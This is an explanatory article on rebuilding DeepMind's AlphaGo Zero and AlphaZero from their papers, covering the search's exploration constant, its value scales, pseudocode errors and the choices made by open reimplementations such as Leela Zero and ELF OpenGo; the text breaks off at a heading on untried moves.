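# Reproducing AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero: unspecified hyperparameters and how they distort comparisons in deep reinforcement learning

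## How do AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learn, and what counts as reproducing them?

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero are game-playing programs from DeepMind that learned by self-play. Starting from random moves and the rules of the game, each played millions of games against itself and trained a neural network on the results. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., October 2017) presented AlphaGo Zero, which plays Go, a game in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. It won 100 games to 0 against AlphaGo Lee, the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Two months later, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) and called it AlphaZero. The final version of the AlphaZero paper,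 *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2018), appeared in *Science* in December 2018.

DeepMind released neither the programs nor the trained networks, so anyone who wanted to check the results had to build a new system from the published description. That description left out several hyperparameters, the settings that designers choose and training does not change. Several groups rebuilt the systems and had to guess the missing values.

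### One network, two outputs

*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) describes the traditional game program as a search function, which looks ahead through possible moves, combined with an evaluation function, which scores each position. AlphaGo Zero keeps both parts, but a single neural network evaluates positions and guides the search.

AlphaGo Zero's network takes in the board as a stack of 17 grids. Eight show the current player's stones, now and at each of the seven previous turns, eight show the opponent's, and one marks whose turn it is. Past positions are included because Go forbids certain repetitions. The network outputs p, a list of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing, and v, a number between −1 and +1. v is the expected result for the player to move, where +1 is a win and −1 a loss, so a v of 0.2 corresponds to a 60% chance of winning. AlphaZero has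 the same two outputs but also allows for draws, which it counts as 0.

### How the search uses the network

Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations. Each pass through the tree is called a rollout because older Go programs ended each pass with a quick, partly random game. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero use v in place of that game. In self-play, AlphaGo Zero made 1,600 rollouts per move and AlphaZero made 800.

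For every move a from every position s in the tree, the program stores the network's probability P(s,a), the number of visits N(s,a), and the average value Q(s,a) of the positions that rollouts reached through that move. A rollout starts at the current position and at each step follows the move with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c_puct × P(s,a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

where N(s) is the total number of visits to all the moves from s. This is the PUCT rule. Q favours moves that have turned out well so far. The rest is an exploration bonus, large for moves that the network rates highly and the search has hardly tried. The exploration constant, c_puct, sets the weight of the bonus against Q.

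Suppose the search has made 16 visits from a position, ten to move A, six to move B and none to move C. The square root of N(s) is then 4. If A has a probability of 0.6 and c_puct is 1.5, A's bonus is 1.5 × 0.6 × 4 / 11, or 0.327.

| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus at c_puct = 1.5 | Total at 1.5 | Total at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.327 | **0.627** | 0.736 |
| B | 0.3 | 6 | 0.10 | 0.257 | 0.357 | 0.443 |
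| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 | **0.800** |

With c_puct = 1.5, the rollout follows A. If it returns a value of 0.30, A's average does not change, but its bonus shrinks with the extra visit, so the next rollout goes to C, which now scores 0.618 against A's 0.609. With c_puct above about 1.65, the search would have tried C immediately. The papers do not specify c_puct.

When a rollout reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once. The program adds the position to the tree, stores p as the probabilities of its moves, and carries v back along the path, adding a visit and updating Q at each step. The sign of v flips at each level because a position that is good for one player is bad for the other.

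After the last rollout, the program converts the visit counts at the current position into search probabilities π, with π(a) proportional to N(a)^(1/τ), where N(a) is the visit count of move a. The temperature τ controls how random the choice of move is. At τ = 1, a move with 70% of the visits has a 70% chance of being played. As τ approaches 0, the probability of playing the most visited move approaches 1. AlphaGo Zero used τ = 1 for the first 30 moves of each self-play game to vary the games, and then played the most visited move.

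### The training loop

Learning depends on the search probabilities π being better than the network's move probabilities p. They usually are, because the search looks ahead and finds stronger moves than the network proposes alone. Training moves p toward π, which strengthens the next search, and the cycle repeats. Training also moves the network's value estimate v toward the results of finished games.

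*ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019), which describes Facebook's reimplementation, divides AlphaGo Zero's training into four components, including self-play workers, a replay buffer and a training worker. The self-play workers play games with the current network and record every position, the search probabilities π at each move and the final result. The replay buffer stores these records, and in AlphaGo Zero it kept the most recent 500,000 games. The training worker draws random batches of 2,048 positions from the buffer, updates the network after each batch, and saves a checkpoint every 1,000 batches.

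The fourth component, the evaluator, exists only in AlphaGo Zero. It played each new checkpoint against the best network so far for 400 games, and if the checkpoint won more than 55% of them, it took over generating self-play games. AlphaZero's workers always play with the latest network. AlphaGo Zero also used Go's rotation and reflection symmetry to turn each training position into eight, a step that AlphaZero dropped.

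DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero in two runs, which comparisons need to distinguish. The first trained a network of 20 blocks (groups of layers) for three days, on 4.9 million games and 700,000 batches. That network beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. The second trained a network of 40 blocks for 40 days, on 29 million games and 3.1 million batches, and produced the highest rating that Silver and colleagues reported. The AlphaZero papers compare AlphaZero at Go with the smaller, three-day AlphaGo Zero.

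At each batch the training worker reduces a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from their targets:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the game's result for the player to move, the sum runs over all moves, and θ stands for the network's weights. The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. The second, the cross-entropy, is smallest when p equals π. The third penalises large weights, which helps prevent overfitting. Its constant c, 0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero, is unrelated to c_puct.

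Suppose the full search in the three-move example above ends with 70%, 20% and 10% of its visits on A, B and C. If the network had given these moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the second term of the loss is 0.83, using natural logarithms. The minimum for this term is 0.80 rather than zero because the search split its visits among several moves. If v was 0.3 and the player went on to win, the first term adds 0.49.

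Tian and colleagues accidentally discovered how much the balance between the loss terms matters. At one stage their code multiplied the cross-entropy by 1/362, so the network learned to judge positions much faster than it learned to choose moves. The program still reached roughly amateur dan level, the level of a strong club player, but then improved extremely slowly.

### Measuring strength: the Elo scale

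DeepMind and the groups that rebuilt its systems mostly state strength in Elo points, a rating scale that comes from chess. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the stronger player's expected score p (here an ordinary probability) is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), which gives d = 400 × log10(p / (1 − p)).

AlphaGo Zero's evaluator required a score of 55%, which is a ratio of 0.55 to 0.45, or 1.22. The base-10 logarithm of that ratio is 0.087, so the difference is about 35 Elo points. AlphaZero's 61% score against the three-day AlphaGo Zero, in the *Science* paper, comes to 78 points. The formula gives no finite value for a 100–0 result, so ratings for such lopsided pairs have to come from a wider tournament.

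Silver and colleagues printed the Elo formula with the exponential function in place of the usual power of 10, but kept the constant of 1/400. With that formula, a 200-point lead gives an expected score of 62%. A figure caption in the same paper equates 200 points with 75%, which is close to the 76% that the power of 10 gives. The printed formula is probably a slip, and the AlphaZero preprint repeats it. A reader who programmed it literally would make every rating gap 2.3 times too large.

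Ratings also depend on who played whom. DeepMind included AlphaGo's matches against human professionals because ratings based only on games among its own programs were unrealistically high. Tian and colleagues describe how this inflation occurs when a project rates each checkpoint only against the previous one. The rating rises as long as each checkpoint beats its predecessor, even if it has become worse against older ones, and it rises further when more checkpoints are compared this way. Two projects' ratings are comparable only if their programs have played each other or common opponents.

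Ratings are more dependable within a single tournament. At five seconds per move, the 40-block AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185, while its network without search was rated 3,055. Much of the program's strength therefore comes from the search, and one of the settings that the papers left unspecified is part of that search.

### Rerunning and rebuilding

To check a reported result, researchers can rerun the original code with the original settings, or they can rebuild the experiment by writing a new program from the published description. Reproducing AlphaGo Zero or AlphaZero has always meant rebuilding, because outsiders had nothing to rerun. The data that DeepMind listed with AlphaGo Zero were two collections of human games. The *Science* paper came with pseudocode, an outline of the algorithm that can't be run as it stands. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) announced that paper on DeepMind's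 website in *AlphaZero*, where the downloads were the article, several hundred games and the artwork. Leaving out the code was not unusual at the time. Joelle Pineau, a computer scientist at McGill University and Facebook, surveyed 50 reinforcement-learning papers from 2018 and found that 55% linked to code.

Rerunning the original code carries over every setting, including any the paper omits, so it cannot reveal that the paper's description is incomplete. DeepMind's own repeat runs of AlphaZero all reached similar strength, which makes a lucky run an unlikely explanation but is little evidence that an outsider could reproduce the result from the paper. Rebuilding the program from the paper does test the description, but a failure is hard to interpret because the cause could be a wrong setting, a bug or too few training games. A success shows that the method works with the rebuilders' choices,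 which may differ from DeepMind's.

| System | First public | Builder | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | DeepMind | Go program trained by self-play, with an evaluator |
| Leela Zero | 2017 | Gian-Carlo Pascutto and volunteers | Open rebuild of AlphaGo Zero |
| AlphaZero | December 2017; full paper December 2018 | DeepMind | One method for chess, shogi and Go, without an evaluator |
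| Leela Chess Zero | 2018 | Gary Linscott and volunteers | Leela Zero adapted to chess, following AlphaZero |
| Minigo | 2018 | Go enthusiasts, with computing from Google | Open rebuild meant to be readable and to follow the papers closely |
| ELF OpenGo | May 2018; paper 2019 | Facebook AI Research | Open rebuild of AlphaZero for Go |
| KataGo | 2019 | David Wu | Go program that modifies AlphaZero's training to need far less computing |

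Computing power was also an obstacle. In the notes to Leela, an earlier Go program, Pascutto recalls estimating how much computation was needed and then starting an open project to share it. According to Leela Zero's project notes, recomputing AlphaGo Zero's network would take about 1,700 years on ordinary hardware. Tian's *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF* gives 15.5 years on one graphics processor (GPU) for the 4.9 million games of the three-day run. That figure fits games of about 250 moves at DeepMind's speed of 0.4 seconds a move; Facebook's own GPUs took roughly one second a move. Volunteers lent their computers to both Leela projects. Facebook used 2,000 GPUs, and *Minigo* (2019), the Minigo project's workshop paper, describes ten days of training on 800 of Google's TPUs, chips made for neural networks.

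The builders also defined success differently. Minigo's developers wanted to reproduce DeepMind's methods as faithfully as they could, and said that producing the top Go program was not a goal. Pascutto called Leela Zero a "fairly faithful reimplementation" but knowingly changed the network's input from 17 grids to 18, because the original input made the edge of the board slightly easier to detect for Black. KataGo's training differs so much from the original that its strength is poor evidence about DeepMind's settings, though its experiments with particular changes are useful.

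Facebook's first strong network, which played human professionals in 2018, came from a training run during which the programmers kept changing the code, and the team acknowledged that nobody could reproduce it. The team then trained another network from scratch with a fixed procedure and published the code, the network and the self-play games so that outsiders could finally rerun a system of this type. The team aimed to reimplement AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero faithfully, "modulo certain ambiguities in the original papers".

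## What did the papers leave out, and when did the missing details appear?

Tian and colleagues tabulated the settings of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and ELF OpenGo, and entered a question mark in the six places where they found no clear value in DeepMind's papers. The table below repeats their main entries and adds a last column with the values from the pseudocode that DeepMind published with the *Science* paper in December 2018. It also adds a last row, on randomly drawn moves, from DeepMind's papers.

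| Setting | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | ELF OpenGo | AlphaZero pseudocode, December 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration constant | ? | ? | 1.5 | starts at 1.25 (`pb_c_init`) and grows with visits, at a pace set by `pb_c_base` = 19,652 |
| Virtual loss | ? | ? | 1.0 | absent |
| Rollouts per self-play move | 1,600 | 800 | 1,600 | 800 |
| Replay buffer | 500,000 games | ? | 500,000 games | 1,000,000 games |
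| Batch size | 2,048 | 4,096 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
| Learning rate (step size in training) | 0.01, falling to 0.0001 | 0.02, falling to 0.0002 | 0.01, falling to 0.0001 | 0.2, falling to 0.0002; Go starts at 0.02 |
| Self-play hardware | ? | 5,000 TPUs | 2,000 GPUs | 5,000 workers |
| Training hardware | 64 GPUs | 64 TPUs | 8 GPUs | absent |
| Score a new checkpoint needs | 55% | none | none | none |
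| Self-play moves drawn at random | first 30 | no limit stated | not listed | first 30 |

The pseudocode gives two of the six missing values, AlphaZero's exploration constant and its replay buffer. The ELF OpenGo paper still marks both as unspecified, though it appeared in February 2019, two months after the pseudocode. The Facebook team knew of the new description, because the paper mentions AlphaZero's growing exploration constant as a variant they did not explore. Facebook had released its first code and network on 2 May 2018, so the team had probably settled many of its choices before the pseudocode existed.

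The AlphaZero column also mixes two versions of the AlphaZero paper. The 64 training TPUs come from the 2017 preprint, but Silver and colleagues reported 16 in *Science*. The learning rate matches the pseudocode's schedule for Go, whereas the preprint started at 0.2 for all three games. Anyone who copied the column would use a combination of settings that DeepMind never reported.

AlphaGo Zero's three question marks remain, since the pseudocode describes only AlphaZero. One of them, the self-play hardware, doesn't affect how the program plays, but without it nobody can calculate exactly how much computation the training took. Tian and colleagues suspected that self-play took the most. Tian estimated that the games of the three-day run required 15.5 GPU-years. To finish them in three days, DeepMind would have needed about 1,900 GPUs as fast as the one assumed in that estimate, running continuously.

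Tian and colleagues also raised a question outside their table. After move 30 of a self-play game, AlphaGo Zero played the most visited move, but they could not tell whether it trained the network to predict only that move or the full distribution of visits across moves. ELF OpenGo used the full distribution, and this guess matched DeepMind's later pseudocode for AlphaZero, which uses the full distribution for every move.

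### Fourteen months of disclosure

The AlphaGo Zero paper, published in October 2017, gave the size of the replay buffer, the number of rollouts and the temperature rule, which controls how randomly moves are drawn. Begué was still unsure how to read the temperature rule and, in *AlphaGo Zero self-play temperature*, asked a mailing list for Go programmers to confirm an interpretation. The interpretation was correct, but Begué had expected the temperature to decline gradually and was puzzled that it took only two values.

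The AlphaZero preprint followed in December 2017. In it, Silver and colleagues listed a few changes and wrote that "unless otherwise specified" the algorithm and parameters were the same as AlphaGo Zero's. The description of AlphaZero was therefore missing the same details as the earlier one. The clause also implied values for settings that the preprint did not mention, such as a replay buffer of 500,000 games. Facebook and the Leela Chess Zero project both used that number, but the pseudocode has 1 million.

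The preprint may have reported its buffer size correctly. Training AlphaZero at Go took 34 hours in the preprint and 13 days, on fewer training chips, in the *Science* paper, so the two papers describe different runs. DeepMind could have enlarged the buffer between the two runs.

DeepMind announced the *Science* paper on 6 December 2018. ChessBase's *The full AlphaZero paper is published at long last* (2018) called it "a godsend" for developers because it settled many questions about training and playing parameters. On 8 December, the GitHub user erenon posted a copy of the pseudocode in *Pseudo code of Alpha Zero* (2018). The volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero had by then been training networks for months.

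Those developers, who call their program Lc0, soon published a list of the differences they had found:

- Leela had drawn self-play moves at random throughout the game. The pseudocode stops after 30 moves, counting both players' moves, or 15 each.
- Leela's search had counted results from −1 to 1, and AlphaZero's counts them from 0 to 1.
- Leela's exploration constant had stayed at 3.4 for a long time, and AlphaZero's grows as the search proceeds.
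- Leela had estimated the value of an untried move from the position before it. AlphaZero treats an untried move as a loss.
- Leela had trained on the last 500,000 games, not the last million, and had produced new networks four times as often.
- The two networks differed in their architecture.

The developers also learned how DeepMind had varied AlphaZero's games against Stockfish, the chess program it used as a baseline. For the first 15 moves, AlphaZero picked at random among moves it rated within 1% of the best.

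They rushed out a trial version, 0.19.1, that made many of these settings adjustable, but warned that most of the new options would probably bring no immediate benefit because networks first had to be trained with them. A setting that affects only the search can be changed in an afternoon, but correcting one that shaped millions of self-play games means generating new games, which takes a volunteer project months.

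### Questions on a chess forum

Some points remained unclear even with the pseudocode. Many of the answers came from Matthew Lai (2018), in *Alphazero news*, a discussion on the computer-chess forum TalkChess. Lai was on the AlphaZero team and co-wrote the paper, but he noted under each post that the views were his own and not DeepMind's.

On 7 December a Leela Chess Zero developer who posts as crem pointed out that the paper and the pseudocode differed on random moves in self-play. Lai replied fifteen minutes later that the pseudocode was right. Crem then asked which scale the search used and whether it really counted untried moves as losses, and Lai answered both questions the same day.

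Three days later Daniel Shawul, who develops the chess program Scorpio, found a mistake in the pseudocode. AlphaZero mixes random numbers into the network's move probabilities at the start of each search so that it considers unusual moves. These numbers should add up to 1, but the pseudocode draws each one separately and never divides them by their sum. In Go, which has up to 362 possible moves, the undivided numbers average 0.03 each and can add up to about 11. Lai checked the original program, which is written mostly in C++, and confirmed that it includes the division and that someone had left it out of the pseudocode by mistake.

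### Five kinds of gap

The simplest omission is the value of the exploration constant in AlphaGo Zero's search. DeepMind reported that it chose the search settings by Bayesian optimisation, an automatic procedure that uses the results of earlier trials to decide which settings to try next. It repeated the tuning for the 40-block network, so AlphaGo Zero may have had two constants. Researchers rebuilding the system had to find a value by experiment, and Tian and colleagues arrived at 1.5.

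Other gaps concern conventions, where the papers give a number without its unit. Both AlphaZero papers score games from −1 to +1, and most readers assumed that the search used the same scale. Lai explained that DeepMind used the −1 to +1 scale only to train the network. The program shifts the network's evaluations to a scale from 0 to 1 before the search uses them.

Whether values run from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 1 changes the meaning of other numbers. An untried move starts with a value of 0, which is as good as a draw on the −1 to 1 scale but a certain loss on the 0 to 1 scale. Gaps between moves' values are twice as large on the wider scale, so Leela's developers had to convert DeepMind's exploration constant from 1.25 to 2.5. Leela Zero's Pascutto had correctly assumed a scale from 0 to 1 because older programs used it, but the project switched to −1 to 1 after other people pointed to the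 AlphaZero papers.

The text can also disagree with the pseudocode. According to the preprint, AlphaZero selected self-play moves in proportion to their visit counts, but the pseudocode does this only for the first 30 moves of a game (`num_sampling_moves = 30`). The preprint's sentence could reasonably be read as a shortened account of AlphaGo Zero's rule, which also stopped at 30 moves, or as one of the exceptions allowed by the "unless otherwise specified" clause. Leela's developers read it as an exception, so their program could blunder at random until the end of every training game. Pascutto thought this would explain much of the program's trouble with endgames.

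Sometimes the authors leave out a whole procedure. The pseudocode calls a function named `softmax_sample` to draw a self-play move, but the function is an empty placeholder. Its name suggests a standard formula in which a move's probability is proportional to exp(N/τ), where N is the move's visit count, but the preprint's rule makes the probability proportional to N itself.

If two moves have 400 and 390 visits, the program picks the first about 51% of the time under the preprint's rule. Under the exponential formula with a temperature of 1, it picks the first about 22,000 times as often as the second, which leaves almost no randomness.

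Lai's answers did not quite settle how moves were sampled in training. Lai wrote that exp(N/10) was correct for the games against Stockfish, and that training had used "softmax sampling by visit count" with a temperature of 1. Read literally, this means training used exp(N). That is hard to believe, because moves were drawn at random to vary the games, and exp(N) would nearly always pick the most-visited move. The preprint's rule is therefore more plausible.

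The pseudocode leaves out other procedures. It has no virtual loss because it runs one rollout at a time, while AlphaZero ran many in parallel. Its search also never checks whether a game has ended, so the network evaluates a checkmate like any other position, although according to the preprint the search scores finished games by the rules.

The last kind of gap arises when the pseudocode is complete but does not work as written. The search compares moves by adding an exploration bonus to `child.value()`, the average value stored for the position that a move leads to. To see whose chances this value represents, suppose that it is White's turn and the search tries one of White's moves for the first time:

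1. The network evaluates the new position, in which Black is to move, and returns 0.2. Because the pseudocode trains the network on results for the player to move, this is Black's expected score.
2. The function `backpropagate` then updates every position along the path. Where Black is to move, it adds 0.2. Where White is to move, it adds 1 − 0.2, or 0.8.
3. The new position therefore stores 0.2, and `child.value()` returns 0.2 when the search next compares White's moves.

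White's expected score after this move is 0.8, so the search should use that number. As written, the search would rate the move below another that gave Black a 90% chance of winning, so White would look for moves that help Black.

Swapping the two cases in `backpropagate` corrects the values of both tried and untried moves. Each position then stores the expected score of the player who has just moved there, so the 0 that `child.value()` returns for an untried move means a loss for the player choosing the move. This matches Lai's confirmation that untried moves start as losses. Replacing `child.value()` with 1 − `child.value()` would correct only the moves that the search has already tried, because it would treat an untried move as a certain win for White. DeepMind's own program presumably does something equivalent to the swap, but anyone rebuilding it has to work this out.

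### Should DeepMind have released the code?

In the forum thread, Shawul and Lai also disagreed about whether pseudocode was enough. Shawul wrote that it would have been better to release the source code and networks "for anyone to test", because many people would not be satisfied with matches that DeepMind had run itself. Lai replied that this would take a lot of work, since AlphaZero depended heavily on DeepMind's and Google's internal systems, and would have little scientific value. Lai thought the ideas and algorithms mattered more than the implementation, and said the team had described them in detail, with "almost-runnable pseudo-code", so that others could replicate them easily. Lai added that someone might build a better implementation, and mentioned Leela with enthusiasm.

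Other forum members asked for less than the full program. One of them, jp, asked what was wrong with releasing only the trained network, in the standard file format of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software. Sesse, a former Google employee, did not think the company would take such a risk just to give the Leela team something to compare its results with. Sesse presumed that the source code would not compile outside Google anyway, and thought it would be easier to give people access to a running copy of AlphaZero.

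The two sides partly wanted different things. A trained network would have let outsiders test AlphaZero's strength against opponents and under conditions they chose, without 5,000 TPUs, but it would not have shown how DeepMind trained it. The source code would have shown the training settings, even to people who could never afford to run it. Pseudocode can help with the settings, but it does not address Shawul's original complaint about testing.

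On the settings, the exchange gives each side some support. As Lai had roughly predicted, Leela's developers built most of the differences on their list into a new version within days, without seeing DeepMind's code. The error in the random numbers, however, shows the weakness of relying on pseudocode. Shawul noticed that the formula looked wrong, but only someone with access to the C++ program could confirm what AlphaZero had done. Readers got that confirmation because one member of the team was willing to answer questions on a forum.

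DeepMind later published a version of AlphaZero in OpenSpiel, its open-source collection of games and learning algorithms, as Madeleine Birchfield reported on the same forum in *Deepmind releases AlphaZero code*. This version was a reimplementation, so it did not give outsiders the program or the networks behind the published results.

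## How much should the search explore, and what is an untried move worth?

Two of the settings that DeepMind left unclear control where each rollout goes. One is the exploration constant, which DeepMind did not publish until the pseudocode of December 2018. The other is the first-play value, which the search assigns to a move it has not yet tried. A rebuilt program with poor choices for both still learns to play, but more slowly or less well, so its developers cannot easily tell that either setting is wrong.

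### What the exploration constant does

The constant c_puct multiplies the exploration bonus in the PUCT rule, so it controls how many visits go to moves that look slightly worse. Suppose the network gives moves A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and the search estimates their values as 0.10 and 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. Each rollout goes to the move with the higher sum of value and bonus. Visiting a move shrinks its bonus, so the two sums stay roughly equal. The table shows how the search divides 1,600 rollouts between A and B.

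| Exploration constant | Visits to A | Visits to B | B's share | Rollouts still on the best line after five moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,426 | 174 | 11% | about 900 |
| 1.5 | 1,201 | 399 | 25% | about 380 |
| 5.0 | 954 | 646 | 40% | about 120 |

The last column assumes the same split of visits at every turn. In a real search, deeper positions get fewer visits and divide them more evenly, so the true numbers are lower, but their order stays the same. A high constant makes the search broad and shallow, while a low one lets it search more deeply but may cause it to settle on a move that looked good early and hardly check the others. Tian and colleagues describe the two dangers as too little exploration and too little effective depth.

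The constant also affects what the network learns, because the network trains on the visit shares as its search probabilities π. At 5.0 the network would learn to choose A 60% of the time, close to the 50% it started with. At 0.5 it would learn to choose A 89% of the time, a much larger change that would be harmful if the search was wrong about the small difference between the moves.

If A and B had equal values, the visits would follow the network's probabilities whatever the constant. Wu (2019) points out this property in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the KataGo paper, and reports informal tests suggesting that it helps the network's probabilities converge. The constant therefore matters only when moves differ in value, and its effect depends on the size of those differences.

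### What the rebuilders tried

The original AlphaGo of 2016 had a published exploration constant of 5, which Plaat describes as a lot of exploration compared with earlier Go programs. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, it had separate policy and value networks and also used quick random games to evaluate positions, so the same constant might not suit the new design.

Tian and colleagues settled on an exploration constant of 1.5 in preliminary experiments, then compared it with 0.5 and 5.0 in training runs of 500,000 batches, a third the length of the main run. They measured each network's win rate against the earlier network that had played professionals. The network trained at 1.5 was clearly the strongest.

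However, the experiment tested only 0.5, 1.5 and 5.0. It rules out 0.5 and 5.0 as better choices than 1.5, but the best value could be well above or below 1.5. All three networks were also still losing most of their games to the earlier network when the runs ended, so the comparison covers only the first part of training.

Minigo's developers recorded their choices in a log, *Results*. For their first run, on a 9-by-9 board in November 2017, they call the exploration constant "a guess at 2.5". In the second run, on the full board, they tried values between 0.8 and 2.0 and saw no real difference. Minigo's range was much narrower than Facebook's, and a broad band of values may work about equally well, so the two results are compatible.

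It is also weak evidence that the constant doesn't matter, because the developers were changing the code throughout that run. At about the same point they found that their schedule for lowering the learning rate was off by a factor of ten, and they had earlier corrected errors in batch normalisation, a step that rescales the signals inside the network. Problems this large could easily hide the effect of a moderate change in the constant.

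Leela Chess Zero used an exploration constant of 3.4 for a long time in its playing program and went higher in training. *Leela in December*, a progress report on the project's numbered training runs, explains that the developers judged the constant too low in Test10 and used 5.0 in Test20, which "had never really worked". Test30 kept 5.0 but added policy sharpening, which concentrates the training targets on the most visited moves, to offset the harm.

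In December 2018 the developers tried AlphaZero's newly published settings in Test30 and concluded that the settings were good and that sharpening was bad. But they had changed several settings mid-run, and they warned that this makes results hard to interpret. KataGo's constant of 1.1 was the lowest that any of these projects adopted.

Testing the exploration constant on a finished network takes much less compute than training a network with each value, but it doesn't show how the constant affects the games from which a network learns. *AlphaDDA* (2021) reports that the rating of a trained AlphaZero-style program barely changed with the constant, except at 0, where exploration stops. The program played only 50 games against each opponent, and one opponent moved at random, so the test could have missed moderate differences.

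*Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (2025) also suggests that a higher exploration constant may help in training, where exploration is essential, and a lower one in play, if the network's probabilities are reliable. DeepMind chose AlphaGo Zero's constant by tuning the search for playing strength with a network from a preliminary run, so another value might have been better for training.

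### One constant on two scales

As Lai explained, AlphaZero's search counts results from 0 to 1, although the papers score games from −1 to 1. To see what this does to the constant, let q be a move's average value on the scale from 0 to 1. On the wider scale the same move is worth 2q − 1. AlphaZero's search picks the move with the largest value of

q + c × B, where B = P × √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)).

Doubling every total and subtracting 1 does not change which is the largest, so the same move also has the largest value of

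(2q − 1) + 2c × B.

An exploration constant of c with values from 0 to 1 has the same effect as 2c with values from −1 to 1. If two moves have winning chances of 55% and 50%, their values differ by 0.05 on AlphaZero's scale and by 0.10 on the wider one, but the same constant gives the same exploration bonus on both. A program that used DeepMind's 1.25 with values from −1 to 1 would therefore give exploration half as much weight as AlphaZero did.

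DeepMind confirmed the scale eleven months after Lai's answer, in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). The paper presents MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns a model of the game instead of receiving the rules. MuZero uses AlphaZero's constants for board games and keeps values between 0 and 1 so that the search can combine them with probabilities. Atari games have no fixed maximum score, so MuZero rescales the values in each search, setting the lowest seen so far to 0 and the highest to 1. Without this step, the same constant would produce different amounts of exploration in different games.

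### A constant that grows

AlphaZero's exploration constant is not actually constant. In the pseudocode, of which erenon posted a copy, it depends on N, the number of visits to the position where the search is choosing a move:

c(N) = ln((1 + N + 19,652) / 19,652) + 1.25

Self-play uses 800 rollouts per move, which makes the fraction 20,453 / 19,652, or 1.041. Its natural logarithm is 0.04, so the constant is 1.29. ELF OpenGo used roughly 80,000 rollouts per move in its matches against professionals, which makes the fraction 5.07, its logarithm 1.62 and the constant 2.87. On the scale from −1 to 1, the two constants become 2.58 and 5.75.

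The growth therefore increases exploration by only about 3% in self-play but more than doubles it in long searches. Each position has its own visit count, so the increase is largest near the top of the tree, while the constant stays close to 1.25 deep in the tree, where positions have few visits.

Increasing the exploration constant as a search grows addresses a problem that Leela's developers had reported. In long searches, their program tended to settle on one move and never switch. *Improving Model and Search for Computer Go* (Cazenave, 2021) also suggests that longer searches benefit from a larger constant. It tested several constants in a Go program, playing 400 games for each setting against the same program with a constant of 0.1. A constant of 0.05 won 58% of its games with 16 rollouts per move but only 36% with 512, while a constant of 0.25 won 47% with 16 rollouts and 66% with 512.

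Cazenave replaced the square root of N, the parent's visit count, in the exploration bonus with N to the power 0.737, and lowered the constant to 0.057. This is equivalent to keeping the square root and using a constant that triples between 800 and 80,000 visits, although Cazenave tested no search longer than 2,048 rollouts. AlphaZero's constant grows by a factor of 2.2 over the same range.

The constant grows in both programs, but its values differ. Cazenave trained the network to predict results as 0 or 1, so the constants of 0.1 to 0.25 are probably on AlphaZero's scale, where they are less than a fifth of DeepMind's 1.29. Cazenave's searches were also much shorter, and the network had learned from games played by KataGo, a very strong program. The best constant evidently depends on the network and the length of the search, so DeepMind's value may not suit another program even after a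 correct conversion.

Converting AlphaZero's formula to the wider scale requires doubling both the logarithm and the 1.25, and Leela's developers added a separate factor of 2 for this purpose. *Learning to play the Chess Variant Crazyhouse above World Champion Level* (2019), which describes the program CrazyAra, and *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) both double the 1.25 to 2.5 but leave the logarithm as it was. With 800 visits the difference is negligible, since their exploration coefficient is 2.54 instead of 2.58. With 80,000 visits it is 4.12 instead of 5.75, which is 28% lower than AlphaZero's.

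### The guesses on one scale

The next table gives the constants on both scales. Minigo's log and Leela Chess Zero's notes describe searches that use values from −1 to 1. Tian and colleagues plot values below zero and mention no conversion before the search, so ELF OpenGo very probably uses the −1 to 1 scale too.

| Program | Constant as published | On the 0 to 1 scale | On the −1 to 1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
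| AlphaGo (2016) | 5 | 2.5 or 5 | 5 or 10 |
| Minigo, first run | 2.5 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Minigo, values tried in second run | 0.8 to 2.0 | 0.4 to 1.0 | 0.8 to 2.0 |
| ELF OpenGo | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Leela Chess Zero, long-standing value | 3.4 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Leela Chess Zero, Test20 and Test30 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| KataGo | 1.1 | 0.55 or 1.1 | 1.1 or 2.2 |
| AlphaZero, 800 visits | 1.29 | 1.29 | 2.58 |
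| AlphaZero, 80,000 visits | 2.87 | 2.87 | 5.75 |

The value ranges in two rows remain uncertain. Wu's formula for KataGo uses an average "predicted utility", but Wu does not give its range next to the formula. Later writers disagree about AlphaGo's range. Cazenave says its evaluations run from −1 to 1, whereas Leela's developers wrote that it encoded a loss as 0 and a win as 1.

On a common scale, ELF OpenGo's exploration constant is little more than half as large as AlphaZero's, although the published values, 1.5 and 1.29, look close. AlphaZero's value in self-play is 2.58 on ELF's scale. Tian and colleagues tested 1.5 and 5.0 but nothing in between, so their experiment does not show whether 1.5 was better than DeepMind's choice. Minigo's developers started with a guess that matches AlphaZero's 1.25 exactly, but later tested only lower values.

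The gap is even wider in long searches. At 80,000 rollouts per move, ELF OpenGo kept its exploration constant at 1.5, while AlphaZero's formula would give 5.75 on the same scale.

### What is an untried move worth?

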